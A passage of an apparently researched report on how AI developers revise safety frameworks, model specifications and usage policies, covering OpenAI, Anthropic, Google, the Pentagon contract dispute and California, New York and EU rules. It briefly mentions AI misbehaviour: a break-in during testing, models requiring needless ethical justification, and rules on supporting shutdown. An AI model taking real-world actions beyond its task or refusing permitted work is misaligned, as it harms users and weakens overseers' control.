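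The delay also weakens part of the case for version 3.0. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended halt. But Anthropic evidently could delay briefly without waiting for its competitors. It could have retained a limited promise in the policy, such as to hold back a training run for a set period while it fixed a known weakness.

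A written rule would have given outsiders something to check. Under version 2.2, training could resume once Anthropic had implemented a published security standard and established that it was sufficient. Now training will resume when the company is satisfied with its progress. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That may be true, but the RSP's formal reporting process covers breaches of the RSP, not of a promise made in an essay.

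After an earlier round of slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not only ad hoc decisions. Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's new practices over time. Until then, the company could restart training in January before finishing the improvements, and this would not break any promise in its policy unless one of the situations in the appendix applied.

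## Model specifications: changes in the text and changes in the model

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do. Anthropic also publishes a constitution, which describes how its AI model Claude should behave and which the company uses in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Editing the constitution or the Model Spec doesn't change a model that already exists. Someone has to retrain the model, replace it or give it new instructions. Comparing two versions therefore shows a reader what the developer now intends, but not whether the model she is using behaves that way.

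### What the documents are for

A published specification helps people tell whether a model's behavior is a mistake or intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A model that first requires an ethical justification is violating the Spec, so the user can report a fault instead of wondering whether OpenAI intended the behavior. OpenAI staff also use the Spec to agree on how models should behave and to design tests.

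OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec but uses different techniques for different kinds of behaviour. It writes the Spec mainly for human readers, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude and uses the text more directly in training. According to Fortune (2026), Claude criticises and revises its own answers during training using the constitution's principles. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic also uses the document to create synthetic training examples and rank answers. An edit to the constitution may therefore change Claude's training material as well as the public document.

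Most of the Model Spec consists of instructions to the model, but some passages are promises by OpenAI. For instance, OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. It also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue.

### Authority levels

Every section of the Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October of that year has five levels:

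- **Root:** nobody can override the rule in a conversation.
- **System:** only OpenAI can override it, for example through a *system message*, an instruction that users may not see.
- **Developer:** a company building on OpenAI's models can override it explicitly.
- **User:** either that company or the person using its product can override it explicitly.
- **Guideline:** context is enough. A request to talk like a pirate implies permission to swear.

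These levels work much like Bradner's requirement keywords. If OpenAI moves a section from root to user level, the model may set aside a rule it previously had to follow, even if its wording stays the same.

Moving a rule to a different level can also affect a promise elsewhere in the document. One of OpenAI's "red-line principles" is that personalisation in ChatGPT should never override anything above guideline level. If OpenAI lowered a rule on honesty from user level to guideline level, this principle would no longer cover it, even if the principle's wording stayed the same.

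### The versions and where to find them

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented a first draft of the specification on 8 May 2024. OpenAI published the second version on 12 February 2025 and the third on 11 April. Further versions followed on 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025, and on 18 August and 29 October 2026.

When OpenAI released the second version, it announced that it would no longer write a blog post for every update. Instead, it opened a public repository with the source text, release notes and an archive. The archive begins with the second version and doesn't include the 2024 draft. Versions also have dated web addresses, so an auditor can cite a fixed edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include shorter summaries, between notices about new and retired models.

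Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. The current text has an undated URL, so a link to it leads to the latest version. By contrast, Anthropic lists the earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on one page, many with redlines.

Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude was a list of principles drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic replaced it partly because Claude had trouble applying the principles to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the replacement as a thorough explanation of the company's intentions and reasons. The new constitution also has some hard constraints, including a ban on helping with biological weapons.

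Tracing a single principle from 2023 is difficult because the new document rarely has a matching line. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* includes an excerpt in which Shany describes the text as mostly broad standards, not clear-cut rules. He also sees more attention to Claude itself, relative to users and humanity, than in 2023. Broad standards may well produce better judgement in unfamiliar cases, but they also make it harder to prove that a commitment has been weakened, since readers can disagree about whether a standard ever required what was lost.

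### Protective passages that changed

OpenAI gives each section of the Spec a title and an authority level, which makes comparison easier. These four changes affected protections for users:

| Passage | Before | After | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules nobody can override (September 2025) | The top level, "Platform", had the same authority as system messages | OpenAI renamed it "Root" and put it above system messages | States the change and the reason |
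| Emotional reliance (October 2025) | No separate section | A root-level section discourages language that could isolate people or make them rely on the model emotionally | Lists it as a new section |
| Irreversible actions (October 2026) | Root level | User level | A changelog line with the new level |
| "Love humanity" (October 2026) | A user-level section | No section of its own | Describes the deletions as style guidance |

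The first change clearly strengthens the Spec. OpenAI wanted to show which parts of the Spec hold in every conversation, and under the new order its own system messages can't override them either. It announced the second change as part of an effort to support people's well-being, including when someone treats the model as a companion. Two months later it added rules for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explains that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults.

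OpenAI added the rule on irreversible actions in September 2025, when its models had begun to do tasks on people's behalf. Under the rule, a model should minimise such actions, disclose them and prefer approaches it can undo. OpenAI announced a change to the rule in 2026 with the line "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle", quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). Zhu would probably call this a partial announcement, because the line doesn't mention that the rule had been at the highest level. It also gives no reason for the change.

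Mowshowitz regretted the change but reported the AI model Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. That may be right when the user makes the decision herself. But at least under the 2025 definitions, a developer can also override user-level rules, and Mowshowitz found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. A company selling a bookkeeping assistant could tell the model not to warn customers before overwriting their records. Other rules in the Spec might still prevent this, but the customers might never see the instruction.

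The same update strengthened related rules. A root-level rule now requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. This would apply to cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. Under a new section, the model should also support human oversight, correction and shutdown.

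"Love humanity" is harder to classify. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance and reorganised the Spec around five values, including "care". Care includes attention to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects, so part of the old idea survives. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity "is not a 'style' to then retire", and a reader looking for lost protections is unlikely to look under style.

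OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the whole rewrite to the fact that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

OpenAI's October 2025 text defines five fields in a message, including its recipient and settings. A copy of the December text on the Chinese developer site CSDN has only two, the sender's role and the content. OpenAI's release note covers this change only with the phrase "minor edits and clarifications". The change isn't silent in Zhu's sense, because no commitment depends on the missing fields. A new sentence nearby is more relevant to users. According to it, the system may tell a model to follow the under-18 rules in a particular conversation, which suggests that the rules might not be applied to a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult.

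Changing the examples can also change a rule. OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample conversations, often about cases near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. If an editor replaced a hard case with an easy one, the rule's wording would stay the same, but the model and its testers would have more room to interpret it. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October 2026 version is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

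OpenAI argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". The archive supports this to some extent, since Mowshowitz published his comparison within five days. But he also found many passages that OpenAI had moved or reworded. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". A weakened rule would be hard to spot in a redline among so many harmless edits.

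### When the text and the model change at different times

OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe model behaviour up to three months ahead. When it rewrote the Spec in October 2026, OpenAI said that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

Sometimes the model changes before the text does. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then a standard model in ChatGPT, to recognise people in distress more reliably. More than three weeks later, it published the matching revision of the Model Spec, which extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania.

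Behaviour can also change while the text stays the same. OpenAI's release notes list no revision of the Spec between 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. In January, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. In March, it released an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Some users may need caveats that others find unnecessary. Comparing versions of the Spec would not have revealed either change.

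In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent on reasoning and unintentionally lowered the "Extended" setting too, which users choose when they want more thorough answers. Users could not have detected the mistake from the Spec's wording. OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

Deleting guidance from the text may not change the model's behaviour. The Spec used to advise models to show their work on difficult calculations. By March 2026 OpenAI's models had learned to do this in training without the advice, and in August the company removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models". If that included the advice on calculations, the models probably still showed their work afterwards.

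### An example with two specifications and two models

Suppose a developer publishes these rules for a model that can manage files:

- **Specification 1, January:** The model asks before it deletes anything, even if the user has told it not to ask.
- **Specification 2, June:** The model asks before it deletes anything, unless the user has told it not to ask.

Model A, trained to follow the first rule, comes out in February, and Model B, trained to follow the second, comes out in September. From June to September, a reader of the current specification would expect the model to delete files on request without asking first, but Model A still asks. After September, people who use the developer's own app get Model B, while a hospital whose software relies on Model A may keep it for another year.

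A tester gives both models the same request: "Clear out this folder and don't check with me." Assuming that training worked, the results are:

| | Judged by Specification 1 | Judged by Specification 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A asks first | Pass | Fail |
| Model B deletes the files | Fail | Pass |

If the developer tests each model against the specification it was trained on, both pass. If the developer tests both against the newest specification, compliance appears to improve between February and September, even though users have lost a safeguard. Detecting the loss requires testing Model B against Specification 1.

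In at least one technical standard, the Model Context Protocol, every request includes the version of the standard that the software uses. An AI model's answer has no similar label to identify the specification behind it.

### What tests against the specification can detect

In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios based on the Spec. The scenarios are meant to cover as many of its statements as possible with a small number of representative examples, and OpenAI uses them to chart how well successive models comply with each section. The company believes the results reflect "genuine and broad improvements", but acknowledges a small effect from judging older models by newer policies, as happens to Model A in the right-hand column of the example.

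If OpenAI removed a rule completely, anyone building a suite from the latest text would have no reason to include a scenario for it, and no model's score would fall. Somebody would have to keep the old scenarios and run them on new models to detect any change in behavior. OpenAI's repository makes this easier by including sample prompts, each tagged with the part of the Spec it tests. An outsider who saved a copy could keep using the prompts after OpenAI removed the passage they test.

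Getting access to the old model is harder than saving the old text. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, and existing conversations with them automatically continued on newer models. Developers can still use some models after OpenAI removes them from ChatGPT, but once that access ends, testers have to rely on recorded answers.

A failed test also doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI has abandoned the rule. Training may not yet reflect a new rule, or may have accidentally taught the model something that conflicts with it. The model may also have learned to give the right answer in training for the wrong reason, so it behaves differently in a new situation. A pass is also limited evidence, because a few examples can't represent everything that hundreds of millions of people ask.

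OpenAI treats accidental conflicts between training and its Model Spec as serious bugs, but it may resolve them by changing either the model's behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sensible if the rule was mistaken. However, it also means that when a model's behaviour violates a commitment, OpenAI can weaken the commitment, and the same behaviour then complies. Similarly, browsers ignored the rule on third-party cookies in the IETF's cookie standard for years, and the IETF then removed the rule. To recognise this pattern, an outsider would need both versions of the text and test results from before the revision.

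Tests of a model's answers are least useful for checking OpenAI's promises about its own conduct. A tester can check whether an answer is accurate, but would struggle to establish whether OpenAI optimised it for revenue. The under-18 rules are hard to test for a more practical reason, which is that a tester won't see them applied in conversations the system treats as an adult's.

### Which models and rules the public text covers

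The overview of the October 2025 Spec says the document applies to "the models that power OpenAI's products" but doesn't name any. It also warns that models in use don't fully follow the text. A customer can't tell from the overview which version of the Spec her model was trained on.

The Model Spec doesn't contain all of OpenAI's rules for its models. OpenAI says the public version "may not include every detail" but is fully consistent with how it intends its models to behave. It can also set system-level rules through more detailed policies or system messages. Much of the work of writing the Spec is simplifying existing internal policies, so OpenAI could revise an internal rule while the public summary of it stayed accurate. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some details private, since a full description of what a model will refuse could help people get around the refusals. But outsiders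 then have to trust that the public and internal rules agree.

One of the red lines partly addresses this by committing OpenAI to further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour beyond the Spec, for instance through system messages or because of local laws. The commitment covers only OpenAI's consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require them to.

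Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with this public text. It also promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from its intentions, for example in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Such reporting could help readers compare a particular model with the text, which a list of changes to the constitution can't do by itself.

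*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on writing model specifications, so each developer largely decides for itself how to describe what its specification covers. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its "mainline, general-access" models and says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. That statement doesn't name those models or the passages that don't apply to them. A protection could therefore remain in the constitution unchanged while Anthropic supplied a customer with a model that the protection doesn't cover.

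## Usage policies: military use, surveillance and exceptions by contract

Besides giving a customer a different model, a developer can write exceptions to its usage policy into that customer's contract. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the US military use its models "for all lawful purposes". It didn't revise its public usage policy for nearly eight months.

### Who makes the promise

Unlike a safety framework, which binds the developer, a usage policy mainly binds the developer's customers. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) incorporate the company's usage policies, so a business accepts those policies when it signs up, and OpenAI can cut off a customer that breaks them.

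The people these rules protect often have no contract with the AI company or its customer. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, customers may not build a facial recognition database without the consent of the people in it. This rule protects a shopper whose face is recorded by a store's camera. If OpenAI and the store agreed to set the rule aside, she would lose that protection without any change to the public page, although privacy law might still help her.

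OpenAI's current text openly provides for such agreements. OpenAI may grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions" for uses it considers beneficial, and an exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. This lets a company keep strict rules for the general public without preventing, say, a government from defending its networks. But the page doesn't list the exceptions OpenAI has granted, so outsiders can't tell which rules apply to which customers.

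### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote them to tell customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others". It kept developing or using weapons as an example of such harm but removed the ban on military use.

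OpenAI's changelog entry for that day reads: "We've updated our Usage Policies to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." Readers could not learn from this that OpenAI had removed a ban, so the removal was a silent change. The Intercept reported it two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first said that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, he said OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the US military's research agency. In a fuller statement quoted by Army Technology, a spokesperson said it hadn't been clear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed this. That is a fair criticism of the old wording, which covered software for protecting networks as well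 as for aiming missiles. This explanation is also more informative than "clearer", but OpenAI gave it only after a journalist had asked.

Felix confirmed that OpenAI barred everyone, including militaries, from using its technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, thought the new wording left room to support military operations as long as the work didn't directly involve weapons.

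It isn't known how much the old ban achieved. In 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found signs, in the form of custom chatbots, that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

By October 2025, the policy required OpenAI's approval for any national security or intelligence use, according to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms. Military customers could now apply for permission for uses that the policy had banned in 2023.

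### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Google's AI Principles bind Google, not its customers, but they also limited what it would sell to governments. Google published them in June 2018 after its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Thousands signed a petition, and dozens resigned. Google called the principles "concrete standards" and listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy. On 4 February 2025 it replaced them with a version that had no such list.

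| What Google ruled out in 2018 | Nearest general language in its 2025 announcement |
|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm; where the risk is material, Google will proceed only if the benefits substantially outweigh it | Google will assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" |
| Weapons and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people | Nothing specific |
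| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing specific |
| Technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Google will "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

The general language covers less than it seems to. In 2018 Google promised not to proceed if the benefits were too small, but in 2025 it promised only to assess the benefits. A promise to respect international law doesn't replace a promise not to build weapons, because international law permits many of them. Respecting international law may limit surveillance more, since some surveillance violates human rights.

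Google announced the revision near the end of its blog post *Responsible AI*, after passages on its annual report and safety framework. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They wanted companies and governments in democracies to work together on AI that "supports national security". They did not mention the four exclusions. The Washington Post noticed the change, according to Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*. A Google spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about weapons and surveillance and pointed to the blog post, according to an OODA Loop summary.

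Senator Ed Markey complained in a letter published by his office that the closest Google's post came to mentioning the changes was a line about pursuing AI "responsibly". That is a little harsh, because the passage on national security hints at the reason for them, though a reader would need to know the old text to notice. Gizmodo reported that Google left the old text online and added a note at the top that it had updated its principles.

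Google's old pledge did not stop it from pursuing military work. Google wrote in 2018 that it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and recruitment, and by 2021 it was bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Neither activity necessarily broke the pledge. Nobody outside Google can tell from the current principles which military or surveillance projects it would still refuse.

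### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic's terms for the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were looser than its general usage policy. The company had said in 2024 that it made exceptions for selected government agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal ruling, reports that the company kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Someone who read only the general policy would have missed the exceptions and their limits.

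In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

Amodei accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, but he objected that some dangerous uses are legal. US agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He also considered current models too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. A contract that permits every lawful use adds no protection where the law has gaps.

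The department worried about depending on a supplier that could change its product. Emil Michael, an under secretary, cited Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's safeguards and weights. He also said that when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, it raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular operations.

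The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said had previously been reserved for US adversaries. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February. It published three "red lines" the next day, together with part of the contract, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026):

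| Red line | Published contract wording |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with a list of laws and directives |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that need a human's approval "under the same authorities" |

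The red lines have no conditions, but the contract's limits depend on what the law and the department's own policy require. If neither required human control of a certain weapon, the published clause would not prohibit using OpenAI's technology to direct it.

OpenAI replied that its models would run only in the cloud, under filters it controls and with its own security-cleared staff involved, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. It also said that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this most clearly for a directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date (25 January 2023), as standards do in dated references, but it gives no date for "Department policy". Unpublished clauses may settle the matter, but as The Intercept (2026) pointed out, the public has no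 proof that the red lines hold.

On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies, the example Amodei gave. It printed the new clauses in full under a dated note at the top of the original post. This is a far better record of the revision than OpenAI gave for its 2024 usage policy. But the usage policy's changelog shows no revision between 29 October 2025 and 21 October 2026, so a reader who followed only that page would not have learned about the agreement.

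In July OpenAI published general principles for national security work. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes the February restrictions as consistent with them, but the principles are looser on weapons than those restrictions. OpenAI won't support systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but people don't have to approve each action and can instead set the type of target, the area and the time limit in advance. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed".

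A weapon that a commander had limited in this way could satisfy the July principles and still cross the February red line. OpenAI's statement can be true of the existing contract, since a contract may be stricter than the general principles, but a new customer might be held only to the principles. OpenAI expects its decisions on individual cases to form a body of "case law", which it plans to share within the company. It promises to communicate any resulting changes to the principles directly, but outsiders may never see the decisions that change what the existing wording means.

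### Where the two companies stand

Anthropic challenged the government under different laws in two courts and got opposite results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence for its actions "slim". According to MeriTalk, the judge found on 27 August that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic but could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

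On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the separate exclusion by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to prevent some national security uses. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that its good intentions didn't matter.

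Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, a company that wants government work has a reason to drop a restriction before anyone asks it to.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The exclusion stands for now. OpenAI still works with the department, under both its contract and the July principles.

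### The White House commitments on Anthropic's website

Anthropic had itself removed commitments from its website a year before the dispute. In July 2023 it and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release, share information about risks and study bias and discrimination. Anthropic listed these on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies' web pages, noticed that the commitments had disappeared from the hub without announcement, and TechCrunch reported this in March 2025.

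Anthropic responded that it still stood by the commitments, that the hub still described the relevant work, and that it would add a section showing where its work matched them. Deleting a web page doesn't withdraw a promise made to a government, and nothing suggests that Anthropic stopped testing its models. But the White House's copy had moved to an archive when the administration changed that January, so readers could no longer easily find the promise on either party's current website.

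In the July 2026 version of the hub, Anthropic's practices are easier to find than its White House commitments. Anthropic describes sharing information with government institutes and researching discriminatory outputs. The sections on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting mention related commitments, such as the G7's international code of conduct and the Seoul summit pledges, but not the White House ones. Without that link, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic considers a practice an obligation to the public or a current choice. It is also unclear whether Anthropic still considers itself bound by the 2023 text.

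### Changes with advance notice

Anthropic, by contrast, gave customers five weeks to read a new rule and object before its effective date. On 8 October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, to take effect on 12 November. Business Standard reported that the ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. The change removed no existing commitments, but it is harder to predict how Anthropic will identify the extreme cases.

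OpenAI posted its latest usage policy on 21 October, with thirty days' notice and a link to the previous version. The changelog entry lists the revised subjects, including model training, children, high-stakes uses and national security. Some of the changes strengthen the policy. For example, the ban on automation without human review, which applied to high-stakes "decisions" in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), now covers "actions", including transactions and submissions.

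The entry is less complete about exceptions. It mentions approval for national security and law enforcement, but not the broader clause that lets OpenAI exempt partners from other restrictions. That clause seems to be new, since it now appears after the list of banned uses, while a saved copy of the 2025 policy has nothing between that list and the changelog. The clause may only put into writing what OpenAI could already do by contract.

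Both companies had a practical reason to give notice of new restrictions, because customers need time to comply. No customer had to change anything when OpenAI dropped its military ban and Google its weapons pledge. The people with most to lose were those who might be harmed by a military operation, and notice would have been useful to them or to anyone speaking for them. With thirty days' warning in January 2024, critics could have asked OpenAI, while the old ban was still in force, whether "harm" covered all military use.

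## What the law requires when an AI developer changes its framework

California's law on safety frameworks gives developers thirty days after changing a framework to publish the new text, so the public may not see it until a month after the change. OpenAI, by comparison, gave customers thirty days' notice before its October 2026 usage policy took effect. New York has copied California's rule. The European Union expects a fuller account of each change, but only a regulator is guaranteed to see it.

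### California: the new text and a reason

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its framework rules apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessments and updates to the framework.

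SB 53 doesn't set thresholds or require outside assessments. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company can therefore drop a ban on facial recognition from its usage policy without triggering these rules.

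The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The Legislature defined twelve terms in this part of the law, but not "material modification". Zhu points out that the phrase applies to the framework as a whole, not to individual commitments, so a company could argue that dropping one promise from a long document isn't material. A state department must recommend updates every year, but only to the three definitions that determine who is covered.

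The 30-day rule also doesn't specify which version the company must follow before it publishes the new one, and it doesn't require the company to keep the old one online.

A company that breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. Only California's attorney general can sue. Staff who assess the risks can report violations, and the law protects them from retaliation.

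SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company wrote that it was keeping a promise it had just removed, the attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. A changelog that left out the removal would be harder to challenge, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Federal contracts can also create exceptions to usage policies.

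### New York's version and the federal plans

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act has the same size thresholds as SB 53 and the same duty to publish a justification within 30 days, and it doesn't define "material modification" either.

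New York requires more detail, since a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten subjects. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers originally set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that they also removed a requirement for third-party audits before passing the bill.

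A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add publication requirements by regulation, so it could probably require a list of changes without waiting for a new law.

Congress can override both states' rules with a federal law. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't repeal those laws.

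Two federal AI bills drafted in 2026 would override state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September Senate draft would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

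Neither draft had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard. If Congress overrode the state laws without including a similar rule, US law would no longer require developers to publish and justify changes to their frameworks.

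### The EU Code: more detail for fewer readers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal obligations.

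Companies that sign the Code make three commitments about revisions to their frameworks:

- They assess the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate or that they aren't following it. The assessment covers any breaches since the last one, with reasons.
- They give each update a version number, a date and a changelog describing "how and why" the framework changed.
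- They give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, unredacted access to the update within five business days of approving it.

The version number should prevent a developer from replacing a framework under the same label, as Zhu found at Meta. The changelog must also describe the change itself, whereas a justification under SB 53 need only explain the reasons for it. But Zhu argues that a developer could meet the requirement to describe "how" the framework changed with a line that identifies the subject of the change but not its direction. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework based on the Code, with separate sections for the assessment and the changelog.

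The public is entitled to see less. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces this part of the Code, which requires companies to publish a summary of the framework and its updates, without sensitive information, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code doesn't require the summary to include the changelog.

The AI Office can see much more. Zhu notes that it receives enough material to count every signatory's silent changes. It also receives a report on each model, which must include the model's specification and system prompt. The experts who led the Code's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered, but still recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

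The Code also limits how far a company can weaken its framework, which the American laws don't do directly. The framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art". The company has to justify its risk thresholds, allow a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. These limits depend on judgement, though, and the company is the first to assess whether it meets them.

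The Commission gained the power to request information, access models and order recalls on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the rules took effect, enforcement starts in 2027, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general has been able to sue since January 2026, but New York can't yet enforce its law because it hasn't taken effect.

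### One weakening under three sets of rules

An invented developer, large enough for both state laws and signed up to the EU Code, has this in version 1 of its framework:

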